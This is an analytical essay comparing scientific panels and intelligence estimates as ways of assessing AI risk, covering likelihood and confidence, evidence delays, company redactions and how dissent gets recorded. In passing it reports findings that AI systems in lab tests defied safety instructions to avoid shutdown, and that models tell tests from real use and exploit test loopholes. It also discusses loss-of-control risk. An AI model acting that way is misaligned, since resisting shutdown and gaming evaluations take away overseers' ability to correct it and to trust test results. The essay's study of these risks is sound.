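# Scientific Caution and Intelligence-Style Judgment in Official AI Risk Assessment

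## Assessments, estimates and warnings

Governments learn about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) partly from two kinds of official document. A scientific assessment is a report in which appointed experts review existing research and state what it supports. An intelligence estimate is a government analysis that judges what is true, or likely to happen, when the evidence is incomplete. Climate ministries have used scientific assessments since 1990, and foreign and defence ministries have used intelligence estimates for longer. Neither form fully suits AI, because much of the research is public and scientists can review it, but many of the harms that worry governments most have not happened yet.

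An assessment typically reports what "the evidence shows". In 1995 the UN's climate panel concluded that the balance of evidence "suggests a discernible human influence on global climate". *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, an article on the OECD's AI site, calls those words historic. In AI, the first report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a UN body, includes the finding that AI systems in laboratory settings have violated their safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. Both statements describe a body of research, and a reader who doubts them can check the studies.

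A typical sentence in an estimate is "We judge it likely." In November 2007, US intelligence analysts judged with moderate confidence that Iran would probably be able to make enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon between 2010 and 2015. Published studies could not settle the question, and the analysts had only fragmentary evidence, but the president needed an answer. The State Department's analysts thought Iran was unlikely to reach that point before 2013, and the estimate records their view under their bureau's name as a dissent, which is a disagreement attributed by name to whoever holds it.

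A warning is a statement, made in time to act, that a serious harm is possible or likely enough to need a decision. The bluntest warnings tell people to act now. When the UN's AI panel launched its report in July 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres, not the panel, told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). But a warning does not have to tell people what to do. A river engineer who reports that a levee may not hold tonight has warned the town, even if somebody else decides whether to evacuate. Experts can include a warning in an assessment or an estimate, or fail to include one, so warnings are not a third kind of document.

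### Likelihood, confidence and two kinds of error

Likelihood is the probability that a statement is true or that an event will happen, while confidence describes how good the evidence behind a judgment is. *More fun with uncertainty guidance* (Pielke, 2011) quotes the climate panel's illustration of the difference. One can have high confidence that rolling two sixes in a row with a die is extremely unlikely, and equally high confidence that a tossed coin is about as likely as not to come up heads.

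Two estimates can give about the same likelihood but with very different levels of confidence. The chance of rolling two sixes with a pair of dice is 1 in 36, a little under 3%, and nobody disputes it. Suppose a researcher also estimates a 3% chance of losing control over AI within ten years, meaning that people could not reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. Confidence in that estimate is far lower because it rests on some experiments and a good deal of argument about systems that nobody has built yet.

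If a government must choose today and can never revise the choice, the two figures should arguably count the same. Most governments can revise, so the difference in confidence matters in practice. The dice figure will still be 3% next year, while one good experiment could move the AI figure to 0.5% or to 20%. Low confidence is therefore a reason to look for more evidence rather than to treat the likelihood as zero.

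Confidence and likelihood are easy to confuse, and climate scientists have confused them. The definitions that Pielke sets beside the dice example equate "high confidence" with about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct, which is a likelihood. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) separated the two in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*. They gave confidence five verbal grades, from very low to very high, and told authors not to interpret it as a probability. They also told authors not to use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge.

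A false alarm is a warning of a harm that would not have come, and a missed warning is a harm that comes without a warning. Given the same evidence, an expert who requires more proof before speaking will raise fewer false alarms but miss more harms. Mastrandrea and colleagues make this point to climate scientists in statistical terms, noting that authors can frame a finding to minimise either false positives or false negatives, and that the choice changes which information gets the emphasis.

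These errors are harder to count than to define. If a town reinforces its levee after the engineer's warning and doesn't flood, the warning can look like a false alarm even if the reinforcement is what kept the water out. And if an expert correctly gives each of many harms a one-in-ten chance, about nine in ten of them won't happen, so the absence of any one harm is weak evidence that the expert shouldn't have warned about it.

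Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this trade-off in AI the "evidence dilemma". The technology changes quickly and evidence about its effects takes time to collect, so proof of a risk may arrive too late to act on. But they also note that governments that act too early may introduce measures that do not work or that do harm. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses the same phrase but focuses mostly on delay, saying that by the time the evidence exists, it might be too late to make the decisions that needed it.

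### The bodies that write them

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the usual model of scientific assessment. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set it up in 1988. According to the IPCC (2024), hundreds of volunteer scientists write its reports for policymakers, using published literature and doing no new research. The IPCC now has 195 member governments. *Climate change assessments*, a 2010 review by the InterAcademy Council, describes how member governments agree the scope of the reports, nominate authors and approve the summaries.

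Governments started the International AI Safety Report at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and a team of more than 30 writes it for policymakers. Nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations comment on the drafts, but Bengio and his colleagues have full discretion over the content, so governments do not approve the text as they do the IPCC's summaries. The first edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

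The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 from more than 2,600 applicants. The members serve in a personal capacity and write an annual report for all member states, with shorter briefs when they see a need. No UN official reviews or approves their findings. Bengio co-chairs this panel too, with the journalist Maria Ressa, and at least two other members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the 2026 International AI Safety Report. Because of this overlap, agreement between the panel's report and the Safety Report is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent assessments.

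The director of central intelligence set up the US National Intelligence Council in 1979, and since 2005 it has worked under the director of national intelligence. Its officers lead the drafting of National Intelligence Estimates, including the one on Iran, for the president, senior officials and Congress. Analysts from the intelligence agencies argue over the wording before the agency heads approve it.

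Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee is older, founded in 1936, and now sits in the Cabinet Office. It brings the heads of the intelligence agencies together with senior officials from departments such as the Foreign Office and the Ministry of Defence. Cabinet Office analysts draft its assessments and the committee agrees them, for the prime minister and other ministers. (The British call these papers "assessments", but in the terms used here they are intelligence estimates.)

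The UK AI Security Institute fits neither category. The British government set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. Its researchers test advanced AI models, report to the government and publish some of their findings. They therefore produce evidence, whereas the IPCC only reviews it. The institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, jointly provide the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report.

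One boundary between these bodies is legal. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that created the UN panel, confines its work to the non-military domain. The panel reads this as excluding even the misuse of chemical and biological technologies where that misuse concerns the military. Intelligence agencies spend much of their time on those subjects. They could therefore assess a military AI risk in an estimate that only ministers see, while the panel, the one scientific body that answers to every country, has no power to examine it.

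### What "unable to warn" could mean

A body built to report established findings may become unable to warn of threats that are not yet established. This concern comes from climate science, where James Hansen has argued that "scientific reticence", a reluctance to state a threat before the evidence is firm, led researchers to understate the danger of rising seas. It extends to AI because the mandates are worded similarly. The IPCC describes its assessments as policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive, and the General Assembly asked its AI panel for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".

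The UN expects warnings from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose *FAQ* describes it as an "early-warning system and evidence engine". The panel's founding resolution, however, asks for assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research" and does not mention warning.

Whether one body can do both jobs depends on what "unable to warn" means. It might mean that the body cannot speak early, cannot give odds, cannot go beyond what its members agree on, or cannot urge action. Critics of cautious scientific panels often treat these as one problem, but a panel could have any one of them without the others.

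Speaking early can mean speaking fast or speaking ahead of the evidence. Speed depends largely on the timetable. The IPCC works in cycles that last years, and the current one began in July 2023. Bengio and colleagues included research published up to December 2025 in a report that appeared the following February. The UN panel can issue a brief whenever it thinks one is necessary, and in September 2026 it issued one warning about loss of control. According to the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the warning does not predict a severe loss of control. Speaking ahead of the evidence is a harder problem, and a faster timetable does not solve it, because a panel tasked with synthesising existing research depends on that research having been done.

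The IPCC publishes probabilities, so the usual contrast between timid scientists and bold analysts is too simple. Its guidance, by Mastrandrea and colleagues, encourages authors to report on unlikely outcomes, because these can matter a great deal if their effects are large or irreversible. But the guidance also expects authors to have high or very high confidence when they state an event's likelihood, and it reserves low-confidence findings for "areas of major concern". That exception might be wide enough for a warning, but the normal practice is to give odds where the evidence is good. The Iran estimate, by contrast, used "probably" for a judgment made with moderate confidence. This looks like a real difference between the two traditions, and it could matter more than any other for AI, where good evidence is scarce.

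The first report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives no odds for the harm it describes. The panel wrote that the gap between AI capabilities and methods of managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The web page for the *Preliminary Report* presents as its "central warning" that safeguards cannot keep pace with capabilities. This can count as a warning under the definition above, since it points to a serious possible harm. But "may" could mean a 1% chance or a 60% chance, and a finance minister would want to know which. An international scientific report can attempt such estimates. Bengio and colleagues included forecasts of AI capabilities made with the Forecasting Research Institute in theirs, though a forecast of what AI can do falls short of a forecast of harm.

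A body that can publish only what all its members accept cannot pass on a minority's warning, however good the minority's reasons. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is somewhat less restricted. It describes its mandate as documenting scientific "consensus and disagreements", though this is its own reading, since the resolution mentions neither. Its disclaimer refers to a "broad consensus" in which no member has to endorse every point, but does not identify who disagreed or about what. The State Department's dissent on Iran made both clear. Intelligence agencies also negotiate their texts, however, and wording that every agency accepts may hide a split just as well as wording that 40 scientists accept.

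Scientific bodies face a rule against urging action. The IPCC does not tell policymakers what to do, the UN General Assembly asked its AI panel for non-prescriptive reports, and the International AI Safety Report makes no specific policy recommendations. American and British intelligence analysts follow a similar convention: they describe the threat and leave the policy to elected leaders. Yet warning is among the oldest duties of intelligence agencies, so a ban on recommendations does not by itself prevent a body from warning. An expert can write, without recommending anything, that a harm has a one-in-five chance of arriving within two years and that the means of preventing it take three years to build.

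## What evidence each kind of body may use, and how late it arrives

A finding about AI can be missing from official documents because nobody has made it yet, because a company has kept it private, or because the document that would report it is still being written. The writing delay is the easiest to measure, since most of these bodies publish their calendars, and it is longest at the IPCC.

### The IPCC's rules and calendar

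IPCC authors may cite more than peer-reviewed papers. According to the IPCC (2024), they can also use conference proceedings and reports from governments, industry and research institutions, provided they check the quality themselves. The procedures that the IPCC (2013) adopted even allow unpublished material, if reviewers can see it and the authors justify including it. The main requirement is therefore that reviewers can inspect the evidence. This excludes very little evidence on ocean temperatures, but it would exclude much of what AI companies know about their own models.

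Each IPCC working group also sets a cut-off date for new papers. In the sixth assessment, a journal had to accept a paper roughly one to three months before the working group finished its final draft. That is fairly generous, since a paper accepted just in time reaches governments within months, but one that just misses the date can wait for years. The working group on physical science closed its sixth report to new papers at the end of January 2021, and the earliest date under discussion for its next report is April 2028. A paper accepted in February 2021 would wait more than seven years for a full assessment, though a special report on a narrower subject might cover it sooner.

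Every report goes through at least two rounds of review. Experts comment on the first draft, normally for eight weeks, and then governments and experts comment on the second for at least eight weeks. Governments send further written comments on the summary for policymakers before they approve it line by line.

The IPCC's special report on climate change and cities had its first author meeting on 10 March 2025, and the IPCC plans to approve it between 15 and 19 March 2027. The three review periods take up 24 of those roughly 105 weeks. Without outside review, the report would still take more than a year and a half, because volunteers in many countries need a long time to draft and revise hundreds of pages.

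Full assessments take even longer. Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues (*Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence*, 2025) date the sixth IPCC cycle from 2015 to 2023 and expect the seventh to end in 2029 or 2030. Governments have spent much of the current cycle arguing about when to publish. Some want all three working-group reports in 2028, in time for the Paris Agreement's second review of collective progress, while others say developing countries need longer to review and approve them (Keating, *Q&A*, 2026).

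*Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four timetables that governments were still considering in October 2026. All four put the physical science report in April or May 2028, but the last of the three reports could come between September 2028 and July 2029. *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (Carbon Brief, 2026) reports that in early December the governments agreed a budget for 2027 and put off the timetable again. The dispute over the timetable isn't about the strength of the climate evidence.

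The IPCC has a shorter format, the technical paper, with review rounds as short as four weeks. But a technical paper may use only material already in IPCC reports, so it cannot include new findings.

### Annual reports and faster updates on AI

The International AI Safety Report does not need line-by-line approval. It cites company documents as well as academic papers, such as AI companies' security analyses on the use of AI in real cyberattacks. Outside specialists read early drafts. Government nominees, senior advisers, civil-society groups and companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, then comment on a consolidated draft. The second edition came out only about two months after its evidence cut-off in December 2025.

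When a yearly report closes to new evidence two months before publication, a finding that appears just before the cut-off waits two months to be included, and one that appears just after it waits about fourteen. In October and November 2025, Bengio's team tried to reduce this delay with two shorter Key Updates, one on capabilities and one on technical safeguards and risk management. They thought the field was moving too fast for a single annual report to keep up.

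The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has had both an annual report and shorter briefs from the start, and has named the environment, child safety and financial markets as possible subjects for briefs. Unlike an IPCC technical paper, a brief can present new evidence. The panel also draws on news reports, preprints and companies' own web pages. Its July 2026 report cites an Anthropic technical report from April and data that the research group Epoch AI published on 28 May, so new data can appear in a UN document within about two months.

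The ban on military subjects is a much firmer limit. It keeps autonomous weapons out of the panel's reports, and General Assembly resolution 79/325 also applies it to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the UN forum where governments discuss AI. The boundary is awkward in biology because it depends on who uses the technology. The panel considers whether non-state actors, such as terrorists, could use AI to make biological weapons. But a test of whether a model helps people design a pathogen is equally relevant to military laboratories. The panel can report the test result but cannot consider what a state weapons programme might do with the model, however early the evidence arrives.

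### Secret sources and fast estimates

Intelligence analysts can use almost any kind of evidence. In all-source analysis, they combine secret material, such as agents' reports, intercepted messages and satellite images, with openly available material, such as journals, company filings and news. They can include a single agent's report in an estimate if they explain how far they trust it. They don't have to show the underlying evidence to outside reviewers, and usually aren't allowed to.

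A US national estimate often takes months, but the agencies can produce one in weeks or, in a crisis, days. An American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba on 14 October 1962. By 19 October the intelligence chiefs had approved an estimate of how Moscow would react to various American moves. But working fast leaves less time to check sources. The October 2002 estimate on Iraqi weapons took about three weeks. Its false claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories relied heavily on one informant whom the CIA had not been able to question.

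Secret collection may also help less with AI than it did with missiles. Many leading developers are American, and US rules restrict what US intelligence agencies may collect about American companies. The CIA may therefore face fewer legal obstacles to investigating an AI laboratory in Hangzhou than one in San Francisco.

### One finding, several calendars

On 19 March 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study of the software tasks that AI systems can complete. METR measured each task by how long it takes a human professional, and found that the length of tasks the best systems could complete had been doubling about every seven months. The finding is a good test case because it concerns the speed of progress and so becomes outdated at a known rate.

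The table shows the number of months from that date to the first publication of each kind that could have included the finding. The last column shows how much longer the tasks would have become by then if the seven-month trend had held. The IPCC does not assess AI, so its two rows use its current calendars. The intelligence row assumes that somebody asked for a fast-track estimate immediately.

| Publication | Date | Months after the finding | Growth in task length |
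|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-track intelligence estimate | By early April 2025 | Under 1 | Almost none |
| International AI Safety Report, first Key Update | October 2025 | 7 | 2 times |
| International AI Safety Report, second edition | February 2026 | Nearly 11 | 3 times |
| UN panel's first report | July 2026 | About 16 | 5 times |
| Special report on the IPCC's cities calendar | March 2027 | 24 | 11 times |
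| First working-group report on the IPCC's current calendar | April or May 2028 | About 37 | About 40 times |

Some of these gaps are partly due to chance timing. METR published its finding four days after the first author meeting for the cities report ended, so on that report's schedule the finding would wait almost the whole length of the project. If the IPCC applied the cut-off rule from its sixth assessment, a paper accepted in autumn 2026 would wait only four to six months. The sixteen-month figure is unfair to the UN panel for a different reason, because the panel had no members for about eleven of those months. It published roughly five months after the General Assembly appointed them.

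The last column shows the worst case, because authors can update a number while they write. The UN panel did this when it cited METR's measurements from May 2026 alongside the original study. It also cited a conference version of the study, which it dates to 2026. If the panel had accepted only that version, it would have lost at least nine months before its members began writing.

### Evidence that does not exist yet

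More frequent reporting helps only when there is evidence to report. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI attributes the evidence dilemma, in which proof may come too late to act on, partly to problems with measurement. AI capabilities are growing faster than researchers' ability to measure them, and the Panel calls the institutions that could test models independently "embryonic".

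Bengio and colleagues report that more AI models can now tell a test from real use, and that they exploit loopholes in the tests, so developers could miss a dangerous capability before release. Climate scientists do not have this difficulty, and it may make the dilemma worse than its name suggests. If models behave differently under test, another year of the same testing might not bring governments any closer to the proof they usually imagine they will get by waiting.

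### Evidence that companies keep private

Some of the missing evidence exists inside the companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the clearest recent example. It examines how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

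METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called this estimate highly uncertain and said that 1.3 times or 3 times would not be surprising. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up.

Those conclusions are public, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious concern that a safety evaluator might well share, because a detailed account of how to speed up AI research would help anyone trying to do it. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also said that much of the hidden evidence had several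 plausible interpretations, so releasing all of it might not settle the matter.

The public evidence supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. METR's main public measure is an index of benchmark scores, on which Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gives 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. The scores of unreleased models make that argument hard to sustain. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, which is directly relevant to whether the acceleration will continue. A scientific panel limited to public data could have reached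 a milder conclusion than METR without being any more cautious.

A company's wording also matters. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic issued in August 2026. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had "not yet" sped up research by a factor of 2. In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Both descriptions fit 1.97, but a minister would probably feel less urgency after reading "not yet" than after reading "roughly two".

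In its review of that report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's earlier *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February report, describes the same dependence. The company's argument in February relied substantially on internal tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey that outsiders could read only in summary.

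Under the IPCC's rules, authors could cite METR's published assessment as a report from a research institution. They could not use the redacted evidence, because their reviewers could not see it, so they would have to vouch for a conclusion without its main support. Intelligence analysts are used to this position. Much like a declassified intelligence estimate, METR's assessment states its judgments and uncertainty but has most of its best sources redacted. But the president can ask to see the sources behind an estimate, while neither the UN panel nor Bengio's team can compel a company to show them anything. A legislature can, and Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

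### How much of the delay is caution

Scientists did not hold back METR's 2025 finding out of caution. The UN panel reported the trend in its first publication, and added that if it continued, AI agents would soon complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. Bengio and colleagues published a similar measurement in February 2026, which showed that agents could reliably do some half-hour coding tasks, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The months of delay in the table come almost entirely from publication dates and, in the UN's case, from the time governments took to set up the panel.

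METR's work at Anthropic also suggests that careful assessment can be quick. METR published on 5 November 2026, a week after its access ended, and gave a wide range around its main estimate. It had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and did not have to satisfy any governments. The IPCC could not copy that arrangement, but the UN panel and Bengio's team, like METR, do not need governments to approve their findings.

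Procedure and caution are hard to separate completely. Governments built long reviews into the IPCC's schedule because they wanted reports that nobody could easily dismiss, which is a cautious choice even if no individual author is timid. Rules about evidence can also make a report more cautious. In 2007 the IPCC left rapid changes in ice-sheet flow out of its sea-level projections because there was too little published research to base them on, and a faster schedule would not have changed that.

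The UN panel is in a similar position on the risk that someone might use AI to help cause a pandemic deliberately. It reports studies showing that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop and deploy bioengineered agents, but says the extent of the risk remains poorly understood. The panel could issue a brief on this next month. Better studies would help, but its members could already state how likely they think such an attack is and how confident they are in that judgment.

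## How disagreement among experts is settled or reported

A procedure for settling disagreement matters most when a few experts see a danger that their colleagues don't. Suppose 4 members of a 40-person group think there is a 20% chance that an AI system will escape its developer's control and do serious damage within three years, while the other 36 put the chance at 1%. The four may well be wrong, but a minister would want to know how many members dissent and why. Whether the minister finds out depends largely on how the group combines 40 opinions into one document.

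### Line-by-line approval at the IPCC

IPCC authors first try to agree among themselves. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes this process as repeated discussion without votes. The authors don't have to agree on everything, but the IPCC's procedures require them to clearly identify "disparate views" that have significant scientific or technical support, and to give the arguments for them. The IPCC also asks review editors, who oversee how authors respond to comments, to make sure that an annex describes any significant scientific differences that remain (IPCC, 2024).

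Governments then "accept" the chapters, meaning they consider them comprehensive, objective and balanced but have not negotiated each line. They "approve" the summary for policymakers sentence by sentence, usually in a meeting that lasts a week.

In *Governmental Approval*, De Pryck describes how governments negotiate a sentence at one of these meetings. The IPCC authors sit on a podium and answer delegates' comments. If they can't satisfy everyone, the chair sends the objectors to a "huddle" at the back of the room if there are only a few, or to a contact group co-chaired by a developed and a developing country if there are more. They then bring new wording back to the full meeting. If a few delegations still object, the IPCC can record their disagreement in the summary, though delegates generally don't want to be named there and ask for a note in the minutes instead. If many still object,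 the governments can delete the sentence.

The 1995 finding of a "discernible" human influence on climate came out of this kind of bargaining. The authors had wanted "appreciable". The Saudi delegation objected, and after a long search for another adjective, the IPCC's chair, Bert Bolin, suggested "discernible".

Governments find it easier to remove a statement from an IPCC summary than to falsify one. De Pryck explains that a change made without the authors' consent would expose the IPCC to severe criticism. In 2014 governments fought over a graph of emissions by countries' income group, because it bore on the negotiations that led to the Paris Agreement. It was removed from the summary but stayed in the longer report. Authors can sometimes resist deletions. The philosopher John Broome recalled that governments were close to deleting a paragraph on climate justice that year, until the authors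 threatened to resign.

On an AI panel with these rules, the four worried experts would probably get a paragraph in a chapter if they had published their reasons. They would have much more trouble getting into the summary, which is the part ministers read. Authors know in advance which sentences will cause disputes, and De Pryck notes that this can lead them to censor themselves. A government with a large AI industry could object that the sentence with the one-in-five figure lacked balance and, with enough allies, get it deleted without having to show that the figure was wrong.

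Government approval can also make an alarming finding more prominent. *Politics of Approval*, a book chapter on the IPCC's approval meetings, describes them as governments' last opportunity to "contain, control or elevate" the IPCC's message. A country that expects to suffer most from a harm has a strong reason to elevate findings about it.

### Coordination and dissent in US estimates

Intelligence analysts also negotiate line by line. For a US National Intelligence Estimate, a national intelligence officer first circulates terms of reference that set out the questions. One or more analysts write a draft, and the National Intelligence Council criticises it. Representatives of the agencies then meet to go through the full text and decide how much confidence to attach to the main judgments. Finally, the heads of the agencies approve the estimate as a board.

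The two procedures differ in who sits at the table. IPCC summaries need the approval of the governments that will use them. The president and the cabinet, who use the estimates, have no formal part in agreeing the text. (They can lean on analysts in other ways, of course.)

An agency that loses the argument can also print a dissent. Analysts used to call this "taking a footnote", although dissents now often appear in the main text. The right to dissent belongs to agencies, so it does little for a minority spread thinly across them. If the four worried experts worked for four different agencies and each lost the argument inside their own agency, the president would read only the majority's 1%. Their one-in-five figure would appear beside it if they all worked for one agency and persuaded its head.

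Even the head of an intelligence system can fail to get an alarming view into an official estimate. In the late summer of 1962 John McCone, the director of central intelligence, suspected that the Soviet Union would put nuclear missiles in Cuba. He had little direct evidence, but he reasoned that the anti-aircraft missiles arriving on the island must be there to protect something. In September he cabled his doubts to his deputy in Washington from his honeymoon in France. The agencies nevertheless concluded, in an estimate approved on 19 September, that nuclear missiles in Cuba would be incompatible with Soviet practice, and they recorded no dissent on the point. A spy plane photographed the missile sites 25 days later.

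Alarming dissents can be badly wrong, however. In September 1961 the agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 launchers for intercontinental missiles. Air Force intelligence dissented and put the number at about 50. The real number was about four. A dissent can also be right but have little effect, like the State Department's in 2002 on Iraq's nuclear programme. Printing a minority view lets readers weigh it, but they still have to judge whether it is right.

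### A chair's decision and a "broad consensus"

The chair of the International AI Safety Report makes the final decision when experts disagree. Under the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a set of rules for the first report, the chair was to seek consensus among the experts whom governments had nominated. If they could not reach consensus, the chair would decide, including on the final wording. Nominees who still disagreed with a near-final draft could have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

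The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) included a page headed "Differing views" with two entries, both from Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe. Seoighe found the report's tone "excessively negative" and worried that readers might think the outlook bleak whatever anyone did. He also asked for more on human rights and on AI's effects on society. Bengio kept the final say over the text.

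The same rules covered the full report eight months later. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) lists no page of differing views in its table of contents, although the contributors acknowledge that they "continue to disagree on several questions". The 2026 edition has no such page either, and Bengio and colleagues describe the nominees' role as technical feedback only.

The report covers disagreement in the wider field, as the 2024 rules required. The interim edition says that some experts thought a slowdown in AI progress by far the most likely outcome, while others thought extremely rapid progress possible or likely. This is more useful than a compromise sentence about "moderate" progress would have been. But a reader can't tell whether "some experts" means a twentieth of the field or half of it, and a policymaker might reasonably act differently in the two cases.

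A chair with these powers could put the four experts' view on the first page, where no government could remove it, but a less worried chair could leave it out. Under the 2024 rules, a government's nominee could then have an entry in the appendix, but the scientists who wrote the report had no such right. So far Bengio has used his authority to produce a synthesis. He has warned publicly about loss of control since 2023, but the 2024 and 2025 editions carry disclaimers that the report does not represent the chair's views.

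The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has no equivalent of Bengio's casting vote, and its founding resolution doesn't specify how its 40 members should decide. Tony Oweke, who previously negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that developing countries wanted governments to have some part in guiding the panel. Richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. The governments couldn't agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague text. At the IPCC, by contrast, a meeting of all member states sets the rules of procedure.

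The members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI settled for a "broad consensus" and affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings, where "unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous". They produced the July 2026 report in three months, with one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. The forty members come from different disciplines and continents, so they must have disagreed on some points.

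Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, accuse the panel of smoothing over disagreement that its mandate is to document. They want it to publish what level of agreement counts as consensus and how it handles minority positions. The criticism is fair about the members' own views, though a little harsh on the rest of the report. The panel describes disputes in the research, such as the widely different forecasts of how much AI will raise economy-wide productivity, but never connects any of them to its own members.

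Tucker and colleagues suspect that any disagreement the panel left unreported more likely came from members who were less worried about catastrophic risk, not more. They question why the subject gets so much space, and observe that the emphasis matches the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members. Perhaps 35 members share that emphasis, or perhaps a few persistent ones won the argument and the others let it go. The sentence about "catastrophic outcomes" would deserve more weight in the first case, but the panel did not record who agreed, which weakens its warning.

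### The origin of COVID-19

Scientific advisers and intelligence agencies rarely answer the same question, but both tried to answer this one, where the alarming hypothesis was a laboratory accident.

| Body | Date of judgment | Most likely origin | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO–China joint study | March 2021 | Animals, with a laboratory incident "extremely unlikely" | None |
| US National Intelligence Council and four agencies | August 2021 | Natural exposure to an infected animal | Low |
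| FBI | August 2021 | Laboratory incident | Moderate |
| US Department of Energy | Early 2023 | Laboratory incident | Low |
| CIA | January 2025 | Research-related incident | Low |
| WHO advisory group | June 2025 | Animals, with a laboratory incident not excluded | None |

The joint study is the clearest example of how an interested party can shape a consensus report. Seventeen Chinese and seventeen international experts had to agree on the text. Peter Ben Embarek, who led the international team, later said that his Chinese counterparts agreed to mention the laboratory hypothesis only if the report did not recommend specific studies of it. The report included the hypothesis but gave it a label that discouraged further investigation.

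The WHO then set up a standing group of independent scientists, the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens. In June 2025 the group concluded that the weight of the available evidence suggested the virus had reached humans from animals, either directly from bats or through another species. It could neither investigate nor exclude a laboratory accident, because China had not shared hundreds of early viral sequences or information about biosafety at the Wuhan laboratories. The WHO had also asked other governments for their intelligence reports.

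The group's 27 members did not all agree. One resigned that week, and three others asked the WHO to take their names off the report. When a body has no good way to record dissent, members who disagree strongly may have to resign, and readers learn very little from a resignation about what the disagreement was.

The same group had handled an earlier dispute better. A footnote in its preliminary report of June 2022 named three members, from Brazil, China and Russia, who opposed further study of the laboratory hypothesis because they saw no new evidence for it. So scientists can publish named dissents, but this one also shows a danger of doing so. Because Beijing had publicly rejected a WHO plan to audit the Wuhan laboratories, a reader could not easily tell whether the Chinese member was giving a scientific opinion or could not safely say anything else.

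The American agencies made their disagreement public. Their August 2021 summary reported how many agencies leaned each way, and a 2023 report named the FBI and the Department of Energy and said they had reached the same conclusion for different reasons. A policymaker could learn from this that serious analysts gave weight to the laboratory hypothesis and that almost nobody had much confidence in any answer. This was only somewhat more informative than "all hypotheses remain open", because the agencies that picked a side did so without much of the Chinese data that the scientists also lacked.

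Publishing disagreements among experts also lets politicians choose the answer they like. In April 2025 the White House published a web page presenting a laboratory leak as the true origin of the Covid-19 pandemic, although no US agency had publicly expressed high confidence in that conclusion.

### What consensus buys

Governments find it hard to disown a statement they have all approved. In 2021 the IPCC's summary called it "unequivocal" that humans had warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land, and oil exporters such as Saudi Arabia approved that sentence. An expert group could have written the same words years earlier without government approval, but they would have carried less weight in negotiations with those countries. De Pryck considers government endorsement one of the main reasons for the IPCC's legitimacy among policymakers, and adds that campaigners now use the approved summaries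 as evidence in court.

Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, similarly credit line-by-line approval with securing political support from every member government, and note that IPCC assessments gave the Paris Agreement its scientific foundation. They also describe an older model, the UN's scientific committee on atomic radiation, which began work in 1955 with American and Soviet members. The committee assesses radiation risks and leaves safety standards to others, which helped it keep the trust of rival states.

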